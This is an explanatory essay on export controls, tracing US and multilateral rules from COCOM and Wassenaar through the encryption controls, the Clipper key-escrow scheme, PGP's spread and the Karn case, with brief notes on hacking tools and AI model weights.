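# Export controls on encryption, hacking tools and AI models: why the early ones failed to stop diffusion and what follows for AI

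## What is an export control, and when has one failed?

An export control is a rule that forbids anyone to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or to hand them to foreigners, without a government licence. States apply such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" items, such as radars and advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The United States restricted the export of strong encryption until it relaxed its rules in 2000. A group of states agreed in 2013 to control hacking tools, and since 2025 the US government has tried to control AI models.

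### Two lists

The United States runs two export control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, services and technical data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the EAR. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

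According to Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About US Export Controls*, exports of items on the munitions list almost always need a licence, while many dual-use items need one only for some countries or buyers. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, described a deeper difference. Officials who control dual-use goods weigh foreign availability, meaning whether other suppliers would replace US ones if the US banned the sale. Munitions law made no such allowance, so officials had to bar a sale that looked militarily unwise even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

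### One sale, from the list to the penalty

Suppose a company in California wants to sell a program for designing computer chips to a customer in Asia. The company first classifies the program. If the program is not a weapon, the company looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software, for example, is 5D002, where 5 is the category that includes information security and D marks software. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items that fall under the EAR but are not on the list carry the label EAR99. Most of them can be exported without a licence.

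Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on where it is going and who will use it, so the same program may go freely to one country but not to another. The company also has to check its customer against the Entity List, a register of firms and people whom officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or at serious risk of becoming involved. Even an unlisted product may need a licence if the buyer means to use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such rules are usually called catch-all controls, the term used by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for a named item. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discusses it as the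 likely form of the order that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application and each recommend that BIS approve it, deny it or return it without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The departments have 30 days to answer. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

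Sources disagree about how long this takes. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts about 30,500 applications, with an average wait of 62 days, which it presents as comfortably within the statutory benchmark of 90. A letter to the bureau from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the same 62 days with 38 in 2023 and cites reports that officials have held routine applications indefinitely. Both can be true, since an average over processed applications excludes those still pending. Exporters surveyed by CSIS reported much longer waits than the 2023 average, though chip-related exports dominate that sample.

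BIS usually approves licence applications. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that the bureau approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023. How readily it grants licences depends heavily on who holds office. By the bureau's count, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while its successor granted 16 new ones from April to December 2025. Both administrations used the same legal instrument, so the list alone would show little about how tight the control was.

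Goods can still end up in the wrong place after BIS approves a sale, so it sends officers to check that they are where the licence requires. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries, nearly all after shipment. Companies that sell without a licence risk heavy penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software of the kind in this example, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Individuals can go to prison. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, and they face up to 20 years if convicted.

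### Exports without a border, and files that anyone may have

US jurisdiction follows an item after it leaves the country. Sending an American product from one foreign country to another is a "re-export" and may require its own licence. Selling a foreign product that contains American parts may also require one. The usual threshold is 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for the most tightly restricted destinations. For some items, including foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology, any amount is enough. Other rules cover certain foreign goods that contain nothing American but are made in a factory that depends on American technology. One such rule, for the weights of AI models, was still in the regulations in August 2026, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider package that included it.

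An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer from Brazil reads controlled source code on a screen in Boston, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, called a "deemed export". Under the EAR, the rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that a machine runs). The EAR goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR is stricter and treats the release as an export to every country whose citizenship the person has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains for the university's researchers. For a laboratory with an international staff, a control on knowledge therefore also restricts who may work on what.

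A large exemption generally puts unclassified technology and software outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, counts release through a public library, an open conference or a website open to all. A programmer may therefore need a licence to e-mail a controlled file to one foreign customer, but generally doesn't need one to post the same file for the whole world. The exemption excludes certain files that let a machine produce a gun, and it covers encryption software only on further conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the controls, but the same code on a diskette is not automatically outside them. The exemption protects science and free publication, and a system without it would be hard to defend, but it also means that a control on software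 works only as long as everyone with a copy prefers to keep it private.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

An export control cannot deny buyers a product that another country will sell them. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies therefore coordinated their controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they founded in 1949 to restrict exports to Communist countries. It had 17 members when it ended. COCOM had no treaty and worked by consensus, which in practice gave any member a veto over another member's export of a controlled item (Congressional Research Service, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, 2006), and the United States was the member most likely to use it.

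COCOM ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 with 33 states, including Russia, and its common lists took effect that November. It had 42 members by 2023 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023). The members agree on what belongs on the lists, but each decides for itself what to license and to whom. They report refusals to one another, but one state may still approve a sale that another has refused, a practice known as undercutting. For the most sensitive dual-use goods, the state that approves the sale need only notify the others within 60 days. American delegates proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked it.

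Members could use their veto in COCOM to stop a sale, and in Wassenaar they can use it to stop a new entry on the control list. SIPRI records that Russia has done this, and a growing number of states and the European Union have responded with controls outside the consensus. The EU's list gained its first such entries in 2025, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Wassenaar still operates, and its members updated the lists again in December 2025. But a government that wants to control a new kind of software quickly will probably have to begin alone or with a few allies, and foreign availability then becomes its main worry.

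### Encryption, exploits and weights

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of a key can read. The key is a string of bits, zeros and ones, and if the method is sound, an eavesdropper has no better option than to try the keys one by one. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the same search would take 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000, times as long, which is some 5,500 years. A regulator could therefore try to separate weak encryption from strong by a single number, the key length.

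An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something its owner did not permit, such as hand over the messages on a phone. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on every device that installs the fix, so an exploit can quickly lose its value. Attackers buy exploits to break into devices, while defenders study and share the same code to learn what they need to fix.

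Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what an AI model does. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the result is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's help or knowledge.

Encryption software, hacking tools and AI models can all be sent as data. A buyer in another country can have a copy in minutes, without a customs inspection, while the seller keeps the original. SIPRI notes that authorities have far more difficulty detecting these transfers than physical shipments, and must rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation afterwards. Unlike a smuggled machine tool, which serves one factory, a single leaked file can be copied and used by anyone.

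### What a control can achieve

Most people judge an export control by whether it achieves denial, meaning that the adversary never gets the item. Denial is the hardest aim to achieve, and governments have others. A control may delay the adversary. It may also force him to pay front companies, settle for something worse or build his own. The government can also use it to learn who is buying. A licensing office that approves 85 percent of applications turns away relatively few buyers, but it learns the names and stated purposes of all who apply.

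Finally, a government can use a control in negotiation by offering to lift it. BIS says it played a part in the agreements that let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy advanced American chips in return for security commitments. A clearer example is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department suspended the rule until November 2026 during trade talks with China. Such a suspension would be a failure if the aim were to deny access to technology, but a negotiator may have wanted the rule in order to trade it away.

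A control that fails at denial can therefore still succeed at delay. If a foreign army gets a guidance chip three years later than it otherwise would have, the control has failed to deny it the chip, but three years may be long enough to field a defence. Arguments about export controls often go wrong because one side points out that the technology eventually spread and the other that it spread late, as if these facts conflicted.

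An export control can delay a given buyer only until the buyer can get an equal product from another source, and smuggling or theft may shorten that delay. If an equal product is already on sale abroad, the control causes almost no delay. The leverage and knowledge that a control provides end at about the same time, because buyers won't make concessions for something they can get elsewhere, and those with something to hide move to sellers who ask no questions. The money an adversary has spent on a substitute is a lasting cost, though it may also have paid for a new industry.

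An export control starts to harm people it isn't aimed at as soon as it takes effect. Sellers lose orders, and buyers in allied countries wait for licences. Chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics. Defenders, who need good encryption and testing tools as much as spies do, go without or use worse ones. Diffie and Landau saw in the computer trade that a ban also sends customers to foreign competitors, which speeds up the development of substitutes that make the ban useless.

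In a hypothetical case, a firm in Ohio sells a program that searches networks for flaws to 200 foreign customers a year, at $100,000 a copy. The government introduces a licence requirement to keep the program from one hostile intelligence service, whose contractor needs 18 months to write an equivalent. The control delays that service by at most 18 months, or by only six if a reseller in a third country passes on a copy after six months.

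Meanwhile, each of the 200 ordinary customers must wait two months for a licence. Thirty give up, which costs the firm $3 million a year, and the other 170 together spend 340 months a year with network flaws they could have found. If the government keeps the rule for five years out of habit, the gain is still 18 months, but the lost sales grow to $15 million. Of that, $10.5 million is lost after the substitute arrives, when the control no longer keeps anything from anyone.

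By this test, a control has failed if the buyer officials meant to keep out got an equal product about as soon as he would have anyway, or if the delay was worth less than it cost. The second condition is harder to judge because the value of a month's delay isn't fixed. The rule in the example may have been well worth $15 million if the government used the 18 months to repair the networks the hostile service wanted to enter, but otherwise it only postponed the break-in.

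## How did the United States control encryption, and why did it stop?

Until the 1970s, the US government hardly needed export rules to keep strong encryption from spreading, because few people outside the armed forces, the diplomatic service and the intelligence agencies had any use for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had most of the expertise. Export law classed every encryption device as a munition, but few companies made them, and their best customers were governments anyway.

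### Research outside the government

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a cipher developed by IBM for federal agencies to use on unclassified data and for businesses to adopt if they wished. It became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The standard shortened the keys from the 128 bits in IBM's original design to 56, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 2<sup>72</sup>. Because the NSA had recommended changes to the design, critics suspected it of adding a back door. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Some of the NSA's suggestions appear to have strengthened the cipher against an attack that few people then knew about.

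Academics meanwhile invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers, such as a customer and an online shop, communicate securely. With an ordinary cipher, they would first have to agree on a secret key. In public-key cryptography, each person has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the other key can read it.

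The NSA tried to slow this research. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, but the talk went ahead after the university's lawyers considered the matter. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the order did not last. Diffie and Landau interpret the government's response as an attempt to gain the kind of control it claimed over atomic energy information, which counts as secret from the moment it is created. The NSA got only a voluntary scheme, begun in 1980, under which authors could send it their papers before publication, and it asked for few changes. Diffie and Landau argue that officials soon realized they could still control the products after losing control of the ideas.

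### A munition with exceptions

A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad applied to the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. The company had to name the final customer, which was difficult for a software maker that sold through resellers. An answer could take weeks or months, often longer than a business would take to buy even a large system.

The National Research Council talked to senior officials and identified two purposes behind the controls. Intelligence officials accepted that they would read less foreign traffic over time, but they wanted to delay that decline. They also wanted to know what companies were making and to influence it, and a company that needed a licence had to explain its product to them in detail.

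Even weak encryption worried the NSA, because the number of people who encrypted mattered as well as the strength of their keys. An agency that taps a busy line has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If few people encrypt, an encrypted message attracts attention and the agency keeps it. If many people do, Diffie and Landau point out, the agency's disks fill up with messages it can't sort.

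The government always allowed some encryption exports. It let banks buy strong encryption for money transfers because it wanted the world's financial system to be secure. By 1990 it had moved products to the more lenient Commerce Department list if they only checked a user's identity or showed whether someone had altered a file. American companies could usually get licences to equip their own foreign subsidiaries. The rules most heavily restricted sales of ordinary software with strong encryption to ordinary foreign customers.

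The export controls also affected Americans, although no law limited encryption inside the country. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and disliked building two versions of a product, so they often sold the weaker export version at home too. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad. The National Research Council found the same domestic effect but described it as a by-product of a policy aimed abroad.

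In 1992 the government opened a faster export route for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, the company that owned the two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4. The National Research Council, using a table from the NSA, instead attributes the route to an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. The State Department sent the software maker a random key and some test data, and the maker encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result was right and the product met other conditions, the product moved to the Commerce list, where the government reviewed each product once instead of approving every sale. One condition was that the program must not run the same data through both ciphers, which might have made the encryption harder to break.

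The council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it most likely a political compromise. The limit can't have pleased either side much, because a patient eavesdropper with a personal computer could break a single message, while an agency that had to sort millions of them would still have struggled if 40-bit encryption had become common.

### Clipper and the spare key

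In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze (2011), who was then starting his career at AT&T's research laboratories, remembers in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to build it into the product and recalled the DES model, and in return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices.

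Clinton administration officials said they saw three choices, according to the National Research Council. They could do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap. They could encourage weak encryption, which would leave businesses and citizens exposed to other eavesdroppers. Or they could encourage strong encryption to which the government held a spare key, known as key escrow. They chose key escrow, and on 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip.

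When two people with Clipper telephones call each other, their devices agree on a new "session key" for the call and use it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Each chip also has its own permanent "unit key", which the manufacturer programs into it. At the start of the call, the chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It puts this encrypted copy and its serial number in a block of data, encrypts the whole block with another key that is the same in every chip, and sends it.

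Police who have a court order for a wiretap record both the call and the block. They open the block with the common key and read the serial number. They then present the number and their authorization to two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, each of which holds one part of the unit key. A computer combines the parts by comparing them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One part alone reveals nothing about the key, so a dishonest official in one department could not listen to anyone's calls. With the unit key, the police recover the session key and can hear both sides of the conversation.

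The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the scheme as voluntary and promised no new wiretapping powers. But the White House said a policy review would consider whether to restrict stronger devices by law if people didn't adopt the scheme, and it declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

When the government invited comments on the proposed standard, almost every written reply opposed it. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, but even federal agencies were free to ignore it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip, priced at over $1,000 a device. To create a market, the White House had told the Attorney General to buy the devices with money from forfeited assets. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units, according to the National Research Council, but that figure includes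 models without Clipper. AT&T sold the Clipper-only model mainly to US government customers.

According to Blaze, researchers at the time asked why criminals would choose a telephone that the government had announced it could tap, how officials would protect the database of keys, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher from the NSA. Clipper also required special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. In 1994 Blaze found that a user could defeat the escrow and still use the strong cipher.

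These doubts explain the hostility, but Clipper probably failed to sell because buyers were paying for a feature that was useful only to the police. A company might need a spare key to recover its stored files, but hardly anyone needs one for a telephone call, as the National Research Council observed of communications in general. To make spare keys more attractive, the administration proposed in August 1995 to ease export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that an approved agent held the spare keys.

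### The National Research Council's advice

Congress had asked for an independent study in the 1994 defence authorization bill, and the National Research Council released it on 30 May 1996, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). Thirteen of the 16 committee members had received security clearances, and many critics of the controls expected the committee to support the administration because of the number of former government officials on it.

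The committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Officials had often said in effect that outsiders could not judge the policy because the important facts were secret. The committee members with clearances saw classified material and decided that the argument did not depend on it. Although the committee accepted that encryption would hamper spies and police, it thought the spread of encryption was inevitable in the long run, because export controls could slow the sale of products but not the movement of knowledge.

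The committee nevertheless advised the government to relax the controls rather than abolish them. It said the government should allow easy exports of 56-bit DES and raise the limit as computers improved. Under its plan, approved companies could buy stronger products if they promised to hand over readable text in response to a lawful request. Exporters would have to give the government the full technical details of their products, including source code. The committee also opposed any law against a form of encryption inside the United States, and it wanted key escrow explored rather than imposed. It hoped that the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

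The committee argued for allowing DES exports partly on intelligence grounds. If American companies could sell only 40-bit products abroad, foreign customers might buy much stronger foreign products that the NSA knew less about than DES. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most commercial purposes for another decade. But Diffie and Landau write that within about two years, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits, since strong encryption seemed to cost no more than weak.

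### From key recovery to the rule of 2000

The administration announced its own plan in the autumn of 1996 (*It Came From Planet Clipper* dates it to October). In 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised in writing to develop systems with "key recovery", another name for spare keys, adopted because "key escrow" had become unpopular. The government also moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The officials who handled them moved too, and many in the industry suspected that little else would change. The Justice Department also joined the process, which gave the police a say in a system designed to serve intelligence agencies.

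The bargain collapsed before its two years were up. In September 1998 the government freed products with keys of up to 56 bits from most restrictions, so companies that had promised key recovery in exchange for permission to export such products gained little from the promise.

That December the administration got the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree that mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits would be free of control, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Several members had not previously restricted encryption exports. If they now did, American companies could no longer complain that foreign rivals could sell products they were barred from selling themselves. But the agreement would work only if each member chose to apply it.

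In April 1999, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial communications, especially those carried by satellite. The US government denied that it gave secret intelligence to American companies, but many Europeans believed the network was a tool of commercial espionage. This gave their governments a reason to want strong encryption for their own firms.

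Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996, the later ones under the name SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption). *From PGP To ChatGPT*, by the consultancy Blue Owl Group, describes a fight over one of these bills in the House Commerce Committee in 1997. Michael Oxley, a former FBI agent, wanted to guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. Edward Markey replied that criminals would avoid products with such access and that no foreign business would buy them. Congress never adopted the access requirement, but SAFE's supporters were also far short of the majority needed to override a presidential veto.

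By 1999 a SAFE bill had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, before the House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The new regulation took effect on 14 January 2000 and largely abandoned key length as the test of what a company could export.

US export controls came to depend on the kind of product and who was buying it. A "retail" product, such as an e-mail program sold in computer shops, was one that a company sold widely and in large volume without adapting it to each customer. The company had to submit the product once for a technical review and could ship it almost anywhere after 30 days if it had heard nothing. Companies could often sell other products to commercial customers without a licence, but needed one to sell them to governments. Equipment meant to protect large communications networks,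 such as a country's telephone network, could never count as retail and remained tightly controlled.

In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States. On 17 July the Clinton administration responded by dropping its licence requirement for exports to the same group of countries. Companies still had to submit their products for review but no longer had to wait for the result.

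### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau give the internet as the main reason the United States loosened its controls. Online trade created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore, and the internet made it harder to stop software at the border. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports, but the National Research Council had pointed to the same pressures in 1996. These pressures don't explain why the government acted when it did, since companies had complained for years and the council's report had no visible effect on policy when it appeared.

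The SAFE bill explains the date much better. If it became law, the administration would lose control of the decision. By changing the regulation first, the administration kept the power to change it back. Diffie and Landau note that Gore was also running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. The bill came from the same commercial demand, so lobbying and Congress were hardly separate causes.

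The evidence for foreign competition is weaker before 2000. Many foreign encryption products existed in 1996, but a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA that January found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council considered competition a serious future risk but found that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap. European decontrol clearly prompted the July 2000 change, but it came too late to have caused the January 2000 change.

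Court rulings gave the government another reason to relax the controls. A researcher had won two rulings that the First Amendment protected his right to publish encryption code, and officials feared a defeat in the Supreme Court. The new regulation helped them have the case declared moot. Open-source software had meanwhile weakened the controls in practice. Its source code is freely shared, so programmers abroad could add strong encryption to an American program that had been exported without it. The armed forces also favored the change because they wanted to buy cheap commercial software, and companies would not include good encryption if that meant they could not export their products.

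Some accounts suggest that the intelligence agencies gave way because they had found other ways to learn what they needed, but the public evidence for this is thin. Diffie and Landau remark that tracing who communicates with whom seems more useful against terrorists than reading the messages, and that only one senator called for new encryption controls after the attacks of September 2001. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him. This could mean that the agencies had better methods, but it could equally mean that they had decided the old controls no longer worked.

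A better-supported explanation is that the agencies had lost interest in the proposed policy. Officials publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals moved towards what the police wanted, which was access to one suspect's messages under a court order. The NSA, however, needed to search large volumes of foreign traffic without anyone's help. Officials told the National Research Council that Clipper was more or less irrelevant to that work. Diffie and Landau say the agencies became less vocal in their support as the decade went on. The final rule suited the agencies better because it kept restrictions on foreign governments and national networks, their main targets.

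Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls kept encryption from wide use for forty of their fifty years, until the needs of business and the spread of computers made the policy a relic of the Cold War. Their description of the outcome as "virtually complete capitulation" seems too strong, since they also describe the 2000 rule as a clever compromise between business and intelligence. The government gave up trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary users, which it could no longer do without sacrificing too much, but kept the part of the control that mattered most to the NSA.

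### What remained

Diffie and Landau wrote in 2005 that a company still had to submit a retail product for review before exporting it. Someone who posted open-source encryption code on the web needed no licence but had to notify BIS. They saw little point in the notification requirement, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway, and thought it might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

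Encryption has never left the control list. As of August 2026, published encryption code was still exempt only under certain conditions, so a programmer who wants to publish such code must first check the export rules, even if equally strong code is already available worldwide.

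## How did PGP and other published code get past the rules?

Officials could control encryption products because the companies that made them wanted to sell abroad legally. But in June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a personal computer encrypt files and e-mail.

### What the program did

*PGP User's Guide* (Zimmermann, 1991) explains how PGP encrypts a message. When Bob wants to send Alice a private letter, PGP generates a random key for that letter and uses it to encrypt the text with a fast ordinary cipher. It then encrypts the random key with Alice's public key and puts the encrypted letter and key in a file, which Bob sends to her. Alice's copy of PGP recovers the random key with her secret key and uses it to decrypt the letter. Zimmermann combined the two kinds of encryption because public-key encryption was very slow.

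Bob can also sign the letter. PGP computes a short digest of the text and encrypts it with Bob's secret key. Anyone with his public key can then check that he wrote the letter and that nobody has altered it.

Diffie and Landau write that PGP's keys were far larger than the export rules permitted. Users could choose public keys of up to about 1,000 bits, though this length can't be compared directly with the 40-bit limit of 1992, because public keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally strong.

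The methods behind PGP were already public. PGP used RSA, the public-key method invented by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and a digest method that the company RSA Data Security had placed in the public domain. Zimmermann's contribution was to combine them in a free program.

### Onto the internet

Zimmermann rushed to release PGP because of a clause in Senate Bill 266, which called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when it had legal authority. The clause was non-binding, but Zimmermann (1991), in *Why I Wrote PGP*, feared that a binding version would force manufacturers to build in trap doors.

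In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls giving PGP to two friends. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service for political activists that people all over the world could use. Kelly Goen posted it to a source code group on Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose messages pass automatically from one computer to the next. Goen also put it on many bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into by telephone. He marked the Usenet posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he thought the label controlled where Usenet sent the program, but it was only advice and had little effect.

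Zimmermann later wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he had hoped PGP would spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments. He could not admit this during the criminal investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. This doesn't strictly conflict with his earlier account, since he could have hoped the program would spread and still labelled it to stay within the law. But the later account makes it harder to believe that the label was a serious attempt to keep PGP in the United States, particularly as Peacenet already had users abroad.

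Volunteers in several countries then offered to improve the program. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, had much better cryptography, ran on several more kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. A later version, 2.3a, came out in New Zealand. By then the United States was trying to stop the export of a program that foreigners had helped to write and were distributing themselves.

### The investigation

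US Customs took an interest in PGP soon after version 2.0 appeared. Federal prosecutors in San Jose, California, investigated Zimmermann from 1993 and put the case before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. They also investigated a second person, whom the defence lawyers never named. Arthur reported in the *Independent* that illegal export carried a maximum sentence of 51 months in prison.

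On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors told Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, that they would not charge his client over the Usenet posting of June 1991. They announced that they would not charge anyone else either, and gave no reasons. The prosecutor in charge, William Keane, told reporters that neither the law nor the encryption policy had changed. McCullagh (1996), in *Re*, reported Keane's advice that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first".

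Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. He could only guess why the government had not prosecuted Zimmermann. Perhaps Zimmermann had not broken the law, or perhaps officials feared that a court would strike the law down. They may also have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American computer was not an export, even if foreigners could download it. The Commerce Department's later rules removed that doubt by defining such a posting as an export unless the site took steps to keep foreigners out.

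Dubois also had to explain his client's motives without conceding intent to export. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, he said Zimmermann had never intentionally exported PGP but had given it to friends because he wanted people to pass it around. A jury might have seen little difference between the two.

Diffie and Landau suggest another explanation, which is that MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book in 1995 and the government did not challenge it. Some later accounts give the book more weight. Foster's *The Gutenberg Loophole* says it forced the Justice Department to drop the case and set a precedent that the Constitution protects code. However, a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges sets no precedent, and this investigation concerned an electronic posting made four years before the book appeared. The book may have made a prosecution look foolish,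 but it can't have been an entirely new problem for officials, who had told another applicant in March 1994 that he could export a book of encryption code.

### Why a book could leave and a disk could not

That applicant was Philip Karn. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it did not control the book, but that this answer did not cover disks containing the code. Karn then submitted a disk with the same code. The department classed it as a "defense article", the legal term for an item on the munitions list, and the U.S. Department of State (1994) reaffirmed this in October. Karn appealed once more within the department, lost again, and sued in September 1995.

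The difference came from how the department read its own rules. Weapons export law exempted "technical data" in the public domain, and a published textbook fell under that exemption. But the munitions list named cryptographic software separately, so the department argued that the software was not technical data and that the exemption could not cover it, even if it was already publicly available.

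In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. He dismissed Karn's claim that the distinction was arbitrary because the law barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list. In addressing Karn's constitutional claims, he assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code, then applied the test for rules that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a rule is valid if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

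The government defended the control as protecting foreign intelligence, which the NSA's deputy director had sworn would suffer if encryption products spread. Karn answered that people abroad could already get the same ciphers from the book or the internet. Judge Richey declined to consider whether that made the control pointless, because he thought the decision was a foreign policy matter for the president. The munitions rules did not take foreign availability into account either.

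Karn also argued that it was irrational to treat the same text differently on paper and on disk. The judge noted that someone abroad could type in the printed code or scan it with text-recognition software. But Karn had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk, and the judge found that reason enough for the distinction. In a footnote, he left open whether the government could also control the book.

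In 1997 an appeals court sent Karn's case back without overturning the ruling, because the Commerce Department had taken over the regulation of most encryption exports. Lewis, a Commerce Department official, then classified Karn's disk under the new rules and wrote that the rules met all constitutional requirements.

### From paper back to software

Scanning a book and correcting the errors did take the extra effort that Judge Richey relied on, but only one person had to do it. Everyone else could then copy the resulting file as easily as any other.

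MIT Press printed PGP in a typeface that scanning software could read easily. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) acknowledged that publishing a large volume of mostly boring source code was odd and gave civil liberties as the reason. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable because the State Department had not cleared it. International booksellers apparently ignored the warning.

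In September 1995, Hortmann announced in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that his students at the University of Bremen had scanned the whole book. The page images took up about 150 megabytes. The students were using software to turn the images into text and planned to find most mistakes through partly automatic editing. They expected the compiler, which turns source code into a form a machine can run, to catch the rest. Hortmann kept all the intermediate files so that he could prove the code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He was still trying to find out whether German law allowed him to publish the result.

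People in Germany had been able to get PGP for years, but Hortmann wanted a copy whose origin nobody could object to. A much larger project in 1997 had the same aim. In June of that year, PGP, Inc., which now developed the program, published the source code of version 5 in 12 printed volumes totaling about 6,000 pages, shortly before it released the program itself. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian activist, and others bought the books and took them to Norway.

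The American rules now explicitly exempted printed encryption code. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes Schumacher as saying that everything about the project was legal and that neither Zimmermann nor his company was involved. PGP, Inc. said it had printed the code so others could check it for flaws. But it also published a book of tools for printing source code and scanning it back in, so it must have expected readers to do more than look for flaws.

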